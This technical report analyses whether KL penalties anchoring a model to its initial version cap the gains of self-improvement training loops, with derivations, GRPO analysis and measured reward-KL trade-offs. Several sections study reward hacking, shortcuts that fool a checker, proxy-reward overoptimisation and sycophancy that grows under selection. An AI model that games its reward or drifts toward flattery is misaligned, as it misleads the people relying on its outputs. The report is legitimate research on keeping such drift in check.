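# Whether anchoring to the initial model limits the gains of self-improvement loops

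## Self-improvement loops, anchors and the question between them

A self-improvement loop trains a language model on its own outputs. In each round, the model produces outputs, some process scores or filters them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The resulting model starts the next round. Over many rounds, the model can change substantially, in both intended and unintended ways. An anchor is any method that pulls the model back toward an earlier model or earlier data during training. The most common anchor is a penalty that grows as the model's outputs diverge from the initial model's. Because the loop adds capability only by changing the model, an anchor that limits unintended changes may also limit the gains.

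This report covers loops that repeatedly train one model's weights. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, separates such loops from automated AI research, where improvement compounds "across systems, not within one". Scribner (2026) reported in *What "RSI" means* that AI already leads about 26% of research and development at the AI company Anthropic. But a penalty that keeps a model's outputs close to an old model's does not constrain a new model that researchers and their AI assistants build from scratch.

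### One round of the loop

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran a self-improvement loop on PaLM 2, a Google language model, using 7,500 competition mathematics problems with known answers. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to every problem, and a program discarded those with a wrong final answer. The researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the data. For example, a hard problem solved in 3 of 32 attempts contributed all three solutions, while an easy one solved in 30 contributed only ten. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the remaining solutions and used the fine-tuned model to write the solutions for the next round.

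The loop makes rare successes common, so it needs some successes to begin with. *STaR* (2022), an earlier loop of the same kind, could not get started with the small model GPT-2, even on arithmetic. Pass@k, a standard measure, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a final answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. Qualities like helpfulness have no such check, so developers usually train a second model to predict human preferences and optimise its score instead. The score optimised in training is called the proxy reward, and the better score it stands in for is called the gold reward. A model can improve on the proxy reward while getting worse at the real task.

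Many current systems shrink the round to a single batch of prompts. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If correct responses earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and 4 of 16 responses are correct, each correct response scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If the responses are all correct or all wrong, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from that group.

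### How a slight bias grows

Selection acts on whatever raises the score, including things nobody meant to reward. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out the arithmetic for a loop in which users pick their favourite among several outputs and the next model trains on the picks. If the users choose from very many candidates and the next model fits the chosen data exactly, one round changes the probability p of an output x with reward r(x) as follows:

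p_next(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)) / (average of exp(r) under p)

If a model gives plain answers half the time and flattering ones the other half, and the score favours flattery by 0.1, each round multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.1), or about 1.105. Flattery's share rises from 50% to 52.5% after one round, a change few evaluations would detect, then to 73% after ten rounds and 95% after thirty. Ferbach and colleagues proved that, in the limit, expected reward reaches its maximum and the variation in reward vanishes.

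It is less clear whether a bias also grows when nothing selects for it. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a proof that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's prior biases if learning from examples in the prompt approximates Bayesian inference. But in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) planted traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism in a model, fine-tuned successive models on their predecessors' outputs, and found that the traits mostly persisted or faded. In the experiments with free-form documents, the traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials. They did grow reliably under repeated preference training, where the latest model's responses served as the good examples and the initial model's as the bad ones. That growth mostly disappeared when each round began again from the initial weights. The experiments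 that trained models only on their predecessors' outputs also restarted from the initial weights, so they provide little evidence about the effect of such training on a model that carries its changes forward.

Tests of general ability can miss the change. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measured a gender gap in how well models predicted people's occupations from short biographies. The gap stayed between roughly 11 and 13 over rounds of training on human-written text. It reached about 14 to 20 under repeated training on synthetic text, with human text as the seed for each generation. The gap generally widened before scores on a broad knowledge test fell much.

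Drift is any change in a model's behaviour that training was not meant to produce. It includes forgetting, which can mean weakened safety behaviour as well as lost skills. Collapse is a more dramatic change, in which a training run's outputs lose variety or its score falls sharply after rising.

### The training objective

The theory of anchors treats a model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy is the model in training. The reference model is the one whose outputs the policy pays a penalty for departing from. The usual measure of the departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions P and Q is

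KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

with the sum running over all responses y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it depends on the order in which one takes them. If the reference gives answers A and B with probability 0.5 each and the policy gives them with 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.37 nats with the policy first and 0.51 with the reference first.

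Most anchors put the policy first in the KL divergence, as KL(policy‖reference). Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that this direction is practical because the trainer can estimate it by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models assign to them. It heavily penalises responses that the reference would rarely give, but only lightly penalises the policy for dropping responses. If the reference gives answers A and B equally often, a policy that always answers A has a divergence of only 0.69 nats, whereas the divergence in the other direction is infinite. *ARMOR* (2026) attributes some failures of KL penalties to this weak penalty, since a policy can shrink to a few shortcuts with little increase in divergence so long as the reference also produced them.

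The standard objective is expected reward minus a weighted penalty:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, and the expectation is over prompts and the policy's own responses. The weight β (beta) sets the strength of the anchor. There is no penalty at β = 0, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. According to Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, early work on language models adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near a target, while later practice settled on a small constant or no penalty. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

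That best policy gives each response the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This formula also determines the best success rate a policy can reach at a given β. A response that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

Ferbach and colleagues found the same multiplication in a loop without a penalty. They showed that, under the idealised conditions above, t rounds of selection lead to the same policy as a single optimisation anchored to the initial model with β = 1/t. Five rounds correspond to a β of 0.2, and fifty rounds to 0.02. Repetition therefore weakens the anchor to the initial model even when no setting changes.

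### Five kinds of anchor

Developers can hold a model near its origin in several ways, and some training runs combine them.

- **A penalty toward a frozen model.** The reference model never changes during the whole process. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, keeps its reference fixed to the base model throughout. This is a frozen anchor.
- **A penalty toward a moving model.** From time to time a newer version of the policy replaces the reference. The replacement is a reference reset, and the device as a whole is a moving anchor.
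- **Restarting from the original weights.** Each round fine-tunes the initial model afresh, so that only the data carries over. Singh and colleagues did this to limit drift.
- **Replay.** Developers mix original data into later rounds of training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that text the model itself generates can substitute for its pretraining data without loss of performance.
- **Averaging weights with the original.** After training, developers take a weighted mean of the new weights and the initial ones, which places the model part of the way back.

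Restarting from the base model and resetting the reference are easy to confuse in the literature. *AdaSTaR* (2025) uses "resetting" to mean restarting each round from the base model, and "accumulating" to mean continuing from the previous round's model. A reference reset does nearly the opposite of restarting, since it leaves the policy unchanged and makes it the new anchor.

A moving anchor therefore limits how far the policy moves between resets, but not how far it moves in total. If each stage of training reaches its optimum, the i-th stage ends at the same policy as training against a frozen anchor with β/i. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses this result to compare the two methods. In its experiments, lowering β on that schedule with a frozen anchor helped, but not as much as resetting the anchor, so the outcome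 depends on the path training takes as well as the optimum it aims for. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, warns that resetting the anchor weakens the tie to the base model's abilities.

Replay, which adds original data in every round, sets a different sort of limit. Ferbach and colleagues proved that it keeps the divergence from the starting distribution bounded while expected reward still ends above its initial level. If half of each round's data is original and the model fits the mixture exactly, no output can fall below half its original probability, so the model keeps bad habits as well as rare skills.

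### Three meanings of "cap"

The statement that an anchor caps self-improvement can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

On one reading, the anchor sets a ceiling that keeps the policy below what it would reach without an anchor, however long it trains. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a technical report from NVIDIA, comes near this view when it warns that a static reference "can restrict learning by penalizing beneficial divergence". Its remedy was to reset the reference whenever progress stalled.

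A weaker claim is that the anchor only slows progress, so the anchored run reaches the same level but needs more steps or samples. In a short experiment, this can look like a ceiling. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write code for graphics processors, compared a penalty of β = 0.001 with none, saw the reward flatten under the penalty, and concluded that the penalty slowed learning. A ceiling would also flatten the curve, and only a longer run could show which explanation was right. Theory can distinguish the two more clearly. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, showed that a strong frozen anchor keeps the policy far from the best one. They also showed that under a weak anchor the policy can nearly lose its best responses and take exponentially many steps to recover them, so loosening an anchor does not guarantee faster learning.

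Under the third reading, the question is how much reward a developer gives up for each unit of drift the anchor prevents. Researchers study this by repeating the training with different values of β to trace the reward-KL frontier, the best reward reached at each distance from the reference model. The frontier is a limited measure of this tradeoff because KL divergence counts wanted changes, such as learning to solve hard problems, the same way as unwanted ones, such as learning to flatter.

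An anchor can greatly reduce the gains from self-improvement. ARMOR reports that a run with β = 0.1 still became unstable after a brief improvement, and that β = 1.0 gave stability only by holding the policy too close to the reference for it to improve. The reference was the best model so far, not the initial one, so even a moving anchor had this problem. An anchor can also increase the gains, if the run without it would have gone wrong. What Broke & Why describes runs in which reward and divergence climb together while scores on held-out tests fall, typically between steps 100 and 300, and recommends a β of at least 0.001. Kevin's reward went flat at β = 0.001. The two studies used different tasks, rewards and models, and a general claim about anchors has to hold across such differences.

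### Whether developers would keep an anchor

If an anchor restrains dangerous drift but reduces capability, a developer competing with others has a reason to loosen it, and may have a reason to loosen it again with each new model. The strength of this pressure depends on how the anchor affects capability. If it imposes a ceiling, an anchored developer would stay permanently behind competitors without one. If it only delays gains, the developer would need more computing time to reach the same result. If it raises the final result, developers would have a reason to keep it even without the safety benefit.

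Developers have already been loosening anchors. Lambert notes in a lecture that the KL penalty toward a reference model is disappearing from recipes for training agents that use tools. Competitive pressure is one possible cause. Another is that developers have less need of the penalty because verifiable rewards are harder to exploit than learned ones.

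## What the mathematics says about a ceiling

The exact optimum of the standard objective shows how much success an anchor would allow if training worked perfectly, so it distinguishes a ceiling from slow training. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to work on optimal control in 2005 and 2007, which language-model researchers adopted in 2019.

### The best policy under a penalty

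For a single prompt, a policy divides a total probability of 1 among the possible responses. At the best division, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the objective. *Learning When to Think* (2026) works this out by setting the derivative to zero, which requires the quantity

r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

to be the same for every response y. A response with a higher reward must therefore have grown more relative to the reference, by just enough for the penalty to cancel its advantage. Solving for the policy gives

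π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the reference model gives answer A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%, and their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively. With β = 0.5, the best policy gives A 35% of the time, B 27% and C 37%, so even a perfectly trained policy would often give A, which earns no reward.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a shorter proof, which rewrites the objective as

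J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The policy affects only the last term, which is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise. So π* is the unique optimum, and the objective for any other policy is lower by exactly β times that policy's divergence from π*.

### The ceiling on a right-or-wrong task

Suppose a correct response earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the reference model succeeds with probability q. The reweighting multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β), so the best success rate is

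p* = σ( logit(q) + 1/β )

Here logit(q) = log(q/(1−q)) is the logarithm of the starting odds, and the logistic function σ(a) = 1/(1+exp(−a)) turns log-odds back into a probability. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes a narrower penalty called CoKL, proves this formula and shows that p* lies strictly between q and 1 for every positive β. In the strict sense, then, a frozen anchor always imposes a ceiling on a task the reference sometimes fails. How low the ceiling sits depends on β and q:

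| Starting success rate | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 0.0007% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

Because β appears in an exponent, the ceiling rises abruptly as β falls. The ceiling passes one half at β = 0.72 for a task with a starting rate of 20%. For a task that starts at one in a million, a rate 200,000 times lower, it does so at β = 0.072, which is only ten times smaller.

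A policy that always succeeds, and otherwise keeps the reference's preferences among correct responses, has a divergence of log(1/q) from the reference, where q is the reference's success rate. This is 1.6 nats for a starting rate of 20% and 13.8 nats for one in a million. The penalty is β times the divergence, so with β = 0.001, even 13.8 nats gives a penalty of only 0.014, compared with a maximum reward of 1. The same comparison shows that with graded rewards, expected reward at the optimum is at most β · log(1/q) below its maximum, where q is now the reference's chance of giving a best response.

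A frozen anchor therefore caps success only if it is strong or the initial model almost never solves the task. Many developers use anchors too weak for that. Kevin's β was 0.001, and *ENIGMA* (2025) notes that TRL, an open-source training library, leaves GRPO's penalty off by default. At β = 0.001, the ceiling on a right-or-wrong task drops to one half only if the starting success rate is about 10^−434. If a run at such a β ends well below an unanchored run, most of the difference must come from how training proceeds rather than from the optimum.

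The formula applies to each question separately, so the average score alone does not determine the ceiling. Suppose a model scores 20% on a test. If it has a 20% chance of solving each question, an anchor with β = 0.1 allows a score of nearly 100%. If it always solves a fifth of the questions and never solves the rest, the ceiling stays at 20% for every β.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters. The same theorem covers an anchor that puts the reference first, for which the best success rate is

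p* = ( 1 − β + √( (1−β)² + 4βq ) ) / 2

With β = 0.1, the reference-first penalty gives a success rate of 90% on a task that starts at one in a million, compared with 2.2% for the usual direction. On a task that starts at 20%, it gives 92%, compared with 99.98%. The reference-first penalty for making a rare response common is small, but it grows without limit as the policy's probability of giving the reference's frequent wrong answers approaches zero. It therefore allows large gains on hard tasks but leaves some errors on easy ones.

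### What β means in a particular paper

The formula assumes that β multiplies the divergence between distributions over whole responses. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows that this divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each token (word fragment). Some training methods average over the tokens instead. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) points out that, for a fixed β, the effective strength of a summed penalty is β times the length of the response, while that of an averaged penalty does not grow with length. If a response has 1,000 tokens, a β of 0.1 on the average is equivalent to a β of 0.0001 on the whole response. The column for 0.1 in the table above would then be badly misleading.

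Averaging over tokens does not always weaken the anchor. The standard GRPO objective, as given in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), divides both the reward term and the penalty by the response's length, so their balance within a response stays the same.

The way programs compute the penalty creates another mismatch. An early token affects which tokens come later, and so how far the rest of the response departs from the reference. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that the usual token-by-token penalty captures only the direct effect at each token and omits the effect on later tokens. Two runs with the same β but different code may therefore be optimising different objectives.

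### How training can stop short

A high ceiling is of little use if the loop never samples a success. The task that starts with a one-in-a-million success rate has a ceiling of 99.8% at β = 0.05, but only about one in 62,500 GRPO groups of 16 responses would contain a correct one. Until a correct response appears, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Over a normal training run, the success rate on this task would look capped with or without an anchor.

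Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, quantify this problem for training that samples from the reference once and then reuses the data. If the sampled responses account for a share s of the optimal policy's probability, the best policy restricted to those responses loses exactly β · log(1/s) of the objective. More passes over the same data cannot recover the loss. The number of samples needed to make rare successes common is on the order of 1/q, so as q shrinks, this number rises much faster than the ceiling falls.

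Training can also go wrong without any sampling error. The 2026 theory paper by Huang and colleagues shows the exponential delay described earlier on a task with one prompt, where the reference model gives the best response at least a sixth of the time. The learner follows the exact gradient, and expected reward rises throughout the first phase of training even as the best response almost disappears. The problem occurs both without a penalty and with any frozen anchor weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy. In the construction, the anchor pulls significantly on the learner only after the best response has become very rare.

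The form of the gradient helps explain this. In the simplified model, the gradient's push on a response depends on both the response's current probability and how far its reward exceeds the average. A common response with a fairly good reward can therefore gain probability while a rarer, better one loses it. As the better response becomes rarer, the push toward it weakens further.

This construction requires rewards with more than two levels. If a response is scored only as right or wrong, the expected reward on a prompt is the success rate, so one cannot fall while the other rises. The result is therefore more relevant to tasks with graded rewards, such as making code run faster, than to mathematics problems with a single checked answer.

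### What changes when the anchor moves

Resetting the reference removes the ceiling. If each round reaches its exact optimum and the reference then moves to the new policy, every round adds another 1/β to the log-odds of success. After K rounds the success rate is

p_K = σ( logit(q) + K/β )

If a model initially succeeds at a task one time in a million and β = 0.5, a frozen anchor holds its success rate at about 7 in a million however long training continues. If the anchor is reset after every round, the success rate is still only 0.3% after four rounds, but it reaches 14% after six, 55% after seven and 90% after eight. Someone who stopped the experiment after four rounds would probably conclude that the model could not learn the task.

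A frozen anchor with β = 0.5/8, or 0.0625, has the same optimum as these eight rounds, so under exact optimisation resets achieve nothing that a weaker frozen anchor could not. But Huang and colleagues showed that resets let the developer keep a strong penalty, which makes each round easier to solve, and still approach the best policy over many rounds. For some simplified versions of common algorithms, they proved that the total number of samples and gradient steps depends on how often the base model gives a best response, without the exponential delay. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that resets achieved a higher true reward than a lower β did, while scores on the learned reward were equivalent.

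Resetting the anchor removes the limit on drift as well as the ceiling on gains. With a frozen anchor, the optimal policy's penalty cannot exceed its gain in reward, because otherwise the reference would score better. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy's divergence from the original model is therefore at most 1/β, or 2 nats at β = 0.5. After the eight rounds with resets, the divergence is about 12 nats.

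This is hard to see from the individual rounds. In the example, no round moves the policy more than half a nat from its current reference, and the eight steps sum to less than one nat. The KL divergence from the initial model can exceed the sum of the divergences at each step, so a developer who tracks only the divergence from the latest reference can badly underestimate the total change.

The 12 nats are also the smallest divergence that any policy with this success rate could have. Raising success from one in a million to 90% requires a large departure from the original model, so a rule that forbids the departure also prevents the gain. However, the moving anchor does not stop a policy from departing much further than the task requires. A very weak frozen anchor has nearly the same defect. At β = 0.001, it rules out only divergences above 1,000 nats.

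On a right-or-wrong task, the necessary divergence stops growing once success is nearly certain, but other kinds of change have no such limit. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a robotics paper, illustrates the difference between local and global limits with a policy that is a bell curve whose centre moves the same distance in the same direction every round. If each step has a divergence of 0.5 nats from the previous policy, the divergence from the original is 50 nats after ten rounds and 5,000 after a hundred. The total grows with the square of the number of rounds because the movement is always in one direction, which a consistent bias in the reward would tend to produce. A policy that moved back and forth would drift less.

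### GRPO with a frozen reference

GRPO complicates the formula for the ceiling because it rescales rewards as training goes on. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analysed a version with a frozen reference, right-or-wrong rewards and exact optimisation in each round. The success rate on a prompt then follows the recursion

p_n = σ( logit(q) + 1 / ( β · √( p_{n−1}(1 − p_{n−1}) + ε ) ) )

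where p_{n−1} is the success rate of the previous policy and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from ε, the square root is the standard deviation of the reward under the previous policy.

The recursion resembles the earlier formula, with β multiplied by that standard deviation. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which widens the gap between a correct and a wrong response from 1 to about 2.3 in the earlier example with 4 correct responses out of 16, but it does not rescale the penalty. The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward is at most 0.5, so the anchor is never more than about half as strong as its β suggests. At a success rate of 99%, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and a β of 0.5 acts like one of 0.05. The anchor weakens as success approaches 1 because nearly all responses earn the same reward, and dividing by the small standard deviation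 magnifies the differences that remain.

The same thing happens near zero, where rare successes receive very large scores. This helps only if the group contains a success at all.

The recursion starts from logit(q) in every round, unlike the formula for a moving anchor, so gains do not simply accumulate. The success rate can settle at a fixed point, a value that the recursion maps to itself. Mroueh proved that every fixed point lies above the starting rate if that rate is neither 0 nor 1. With q = 20% and β = 1, the success rate rises to 75% after one round and then declines to a fixed point of about 68%, compared with a ceiling of 40% without the rescaling. With β = 0.5, it reaches 97% after one round and practically 100% after two, compared with a ceiling of 65% without the rescaling.

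The recursion can have several fixed points. In the example with β = 1, a policy that reached 95% would continue toward 100% instead of falling back to 68%, because the anchor is weak at high success rates. The recursion can also fail to settle. With β = 5 and a starting rate of 0.1%, large scores for rare successes raise the rate to 35% in one round. At 35% the scores are much smaller, and the strong anchor pulls the rate back to about 0.15% in the next round. Real training takes many small steps and would probably smooth such swings, although Mroueh observed oscillations on some questions.

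The weakening depends on where the developer puts the penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* explains that normalisation rescales any change already made to the reward along with the reward itself, but does not rescale a separate penalty. If a developer subtracts the penalty from each reward before normalising, the anchor does not weaken in this way. Two developers could therefore both report GRPO with β = 0.1 and have anchors of very different strength.

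Mroueh also compared the theory with a real run, in which Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, was trained on GSM8K's grade-school mathematics problems with β = 0.1. At that β, the recursion predicts nearly complete success on any question that the initial model answers correctly even one time in a million. After one pass through the training questions, average success on the test questions had risen from 21% to 37.5%.

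Success rates rose toward their predicted fixed points during training but stopped improving before reaching them, which Mroueh attributed to computational and statistical errors. They barely changed on questions where they started at zero, as the theory predicts. The test questions also differed from the training questions, and the recursion does not describe how well learning carries over between them. The experiment had no unanchored run for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the shortfall the anchor caused. Because training stalled short of the predicted fixed points, a success rate far below 100% at β = 0.1 is not evidence that training has reached the anchor's ceiling.

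### Answers the model does not already give

Neither a weak anchor nor a reset helps with a response that the reference never gives, because any policy that assigns probability to it has infinite divergence from the reference. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) covers the extreme case in which the reference never succeeds on a prompt. The best anchored policy for that prompt is then the reference itself, because there are no correct responses to reinforce and any change would only add to the penalty.

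*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that language models usually give each token a positive probability, but the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small. So in practice, the limit is usually the number of attempts needed to find a good response. Unanchored loops face the same limit, because they also need some successes to start from.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same first author as the 2026 theory, made this dependence precise. It studied loops that have no outside check and use the model's own confidence as the reward. The aim is to train a model that reliably gives the response that is most probable under the original model. Producing that response can be hard even when scoring it is easy, because a model writes one token at a time, and choosing the most likely token at each step may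 not produce the most likely whole response.

Their measure of difficulty is the coverage coefficient:

C = average over prompts of 1 / π_base( y*(x) | x )

Here π_base is the original model and y*(x) is its most probable response to prompt x. For one prompt, 1/π_base is the expected number of attempts needed to produce that response. A few hard prompts can dominate the average. If the best response has a probability of one half on 99% of prompts and one in a million on the other 1%, the coefficient is about 10,000.

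The paper proves that any method limited to sampling responses from the base model and reading their probabilities needs, in the worst case, a number of samples roughly proportional to C. Sampling many responses and fine-tuning on the highest-scoring one comes close to this limit, so no method of this kind could do much better. The base model must already cover good answers well enough for the loop to find them.

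This limit applies to a particular class of methods. The same paper analyses an algorithm that explores during training, with a bonus for trying responses it would otherwise neglect. The number of samples it needs depends on how well lessons from some responses extend to others, not on the base model's coverage, and can be much smaller if the set of possible models has a helpful structure. The result suggests that a loop could overcome poor coverage by learning something general from the responses it does find, but it does not establish that current language models have the required structure.

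In loops without an outside check, a moderate anchor can also limit the outcome more than the table for right-or-wrong tasks suggests. When the reward is the logarithm of the base model's own probability, the optimal policy raises each of those probabilities to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose the best response is 10% more probable than its only rival. The optimal policy then prefers it by odds of about 15,000 to 1 with β = 0.01, but only 2.9 to 1 with β = 0.1. Because the two rewards are so close, even a fairly weak penalty keeps the policy from strongly preferring the better response.

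The most probable response may be wrong. Huang and colleagues tested the underlying idea in 2025 by taking 50 samples from a model and keeping the most probable one. Compared with choosing the most likely token at each step, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on competition mathematics by about 26% in relative terms, but lowered Phi-3 Small's accuracy on chemistry questions by about 9%. Coverage in the theorem refers to the model's most probable answers, which are useful only to the extent that more probable answers are more likely to be correct.

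### What the calculations assume

The formulas for the ceiling assume exact optimisation over every possible policy. A real model can represent only some policies, and gradient descent finds only some of those. The formulas therefore give an upper limit on the training objective, and the GSM8K run shows how far below that limit a short run can end. Mroueh also left out clipping, a standard part of GRPO that removes the incentive for large changes in a single update. Clipping could slow progress toward the fixed point or prevent some of the large jumps in the recursion.

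They also assume that the reward measures what the developer wants. Suppose a checking program accepts genuine solutions but also wrongly accepts a shortcut, and the reference produces these 1% and 0.1% of the time. Both earn a reward of 1, so the reweighting multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. With a weak anchor, nearly all responses are accepted, but genuine solutions still outnumber shortcuts by only ten to one. The true success rate at the optimum therefore cannot exceed 91%, regardless of β or the number of exact resets that follow.

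If the shortcut earns even slightly more reward than a genuine solution, weakening the anchor favors the shortcut. With a reward advantage of 0.1, the shortcut's probability relative to the genuine solution's grows by a factor of 2.7 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.01, where the shortcut takes over almost completely. Loosening the anchor would then lower the gold reward, which is the one the developer cares about, and a ceiling on the proxy reward can protect it.

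Finally, the calculations treat each prompt separately, although a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Practice on easy problems can teach methods that make a hard problem solvable, so a success rate that starts near zero can rise. Because the weights are shared, training on some prompts can also make answers to others worse. The KL penalty usually covers only the training prompts, so a policy that stays close to the reference on mathematics problems may still change its answers to requests outside the training set.

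## Measured trade-offs between reward and distance from the starting model

The formulas for the ceiling describe a perfectly trained policy, while measurements of the reward-KL frontier show what real training achieves. Researchers sample responses from checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved during or after training, and use them to estimate each checkpoint's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model. They then plot each checkpoint as a point, with reward on the vertical axis and divergence on the horizontal axis. The best checkpoints lie toward the upper left, where reward is high and divergence is low.

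Researchers can plot successive checkpoints from one run, or train many models with different values of β and plot where each one ends. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) used the second method to compare two training algorithms on summarisation and dialogue. The two curves nearly coincided, and most of the remaining differences looked like noise, so small gaps between published curves may not reflect real differences between algorithms. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), ordinary training moved too far from the reference and then returned part of the way, so a rule that stops training at a fixed divergence could have ended that run too early.

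On a plot of reward against distance from the starting model, an anchor determines how far along the curve a run travels. It might also change the curve, by steering training toward checkpoints with more reward at the same distance. If it doesn't change the curve, a developer could get the same result by training without the anchor and stopping at the same distance.

### The early square-root relation

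The best-known early measurements, made on models that are now old, are in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Bai, Jones and colleagues trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against learned models of human preference. Reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence. The researchers' explanation is that a small change to the policy alters the reward in proportion to the size of the change, but the divergence in proportion to its square.

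Their anchor was weak, since with β = 0.001 and a divergence usually below 100 nats, the penalty was usually below 0.1. On their reward scale, a difference of 0.1 corresponds to a 52.5% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. They suggested that the penalty might be unnecessary.

The reward in this relation was a proxy, so Bai and colleagues tested it by splitting their preference data in half and training a separate preference model on each half. They used one model to train the policy and the other only to evaluate it. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the evaluation model's score was lower, probably because the policy was exploiting errors in the model that supplied its reward.

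### The peak in gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far such exploitation goes. Human judgements of every checkpoint would have cost too much, so they instead used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They then optimised policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the proxies.

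The experiments used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, but it changes the distribution of responses. The KL divergence of this distribution from the original model's is log n − (n−1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, the response with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, it was a passage about a tornado, with nearly four times the proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and the top-scoring response by proxy among 30,000 samples, about a pothole, had a higher gold score than "A sponge". Averaged over many questions, however, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell,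 while the proxy reward kept rising.

Two formulas fitted the gold reward R, measured relative to the initial model. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, they are

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·log d)

The constant a reflects the early gain, and b reflects how quickly exploitation erodes it. Both depend on the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so gold reward peaked higher and at a greater divergence. Policy size mattered less. The larger policy gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller policy's. The best-of-n formula, which the researchers chose using data up to n = 1,000, predicted results up to n = 60,000.

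The formula for reinforcement learning implies the same trade-off around the peak for any a and b. If x is the ratio of d to its value at the peak, the gold reward is x · (1 − log x) times the peak reward.

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Gold reward, relative to the peak |
|---|---|
| 10% | 68% |
| 25% | 85% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% |
| 200% | 92% |
| 400% | 61% |
| 740% | 0% |

Under the formula, an anchor that holds a run to half the best divergence gives up about 5% of the available gain, and one that holds it to a tenth gives up about a third. Going to four times the best divergence loses 39%. The formula is unreliable very close to the initial model, where it implies that the gain rises infinitely steeply.

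These runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. They found that the gold reward depended only on the distance from the starting model. A penalty made the run settle at a shorter distance, much like stopping training early. At the same distance, the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward, so anyone looking only at the proxy reward would have wrongly concluded that the penalty helped.

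The researchers warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Their runs without a penalty were still partly restrained, because PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used, discourages large departures from a recent version of the policy. This made the policy diverge more slowly from the initial model. It also seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, though the researchers could not explain why.

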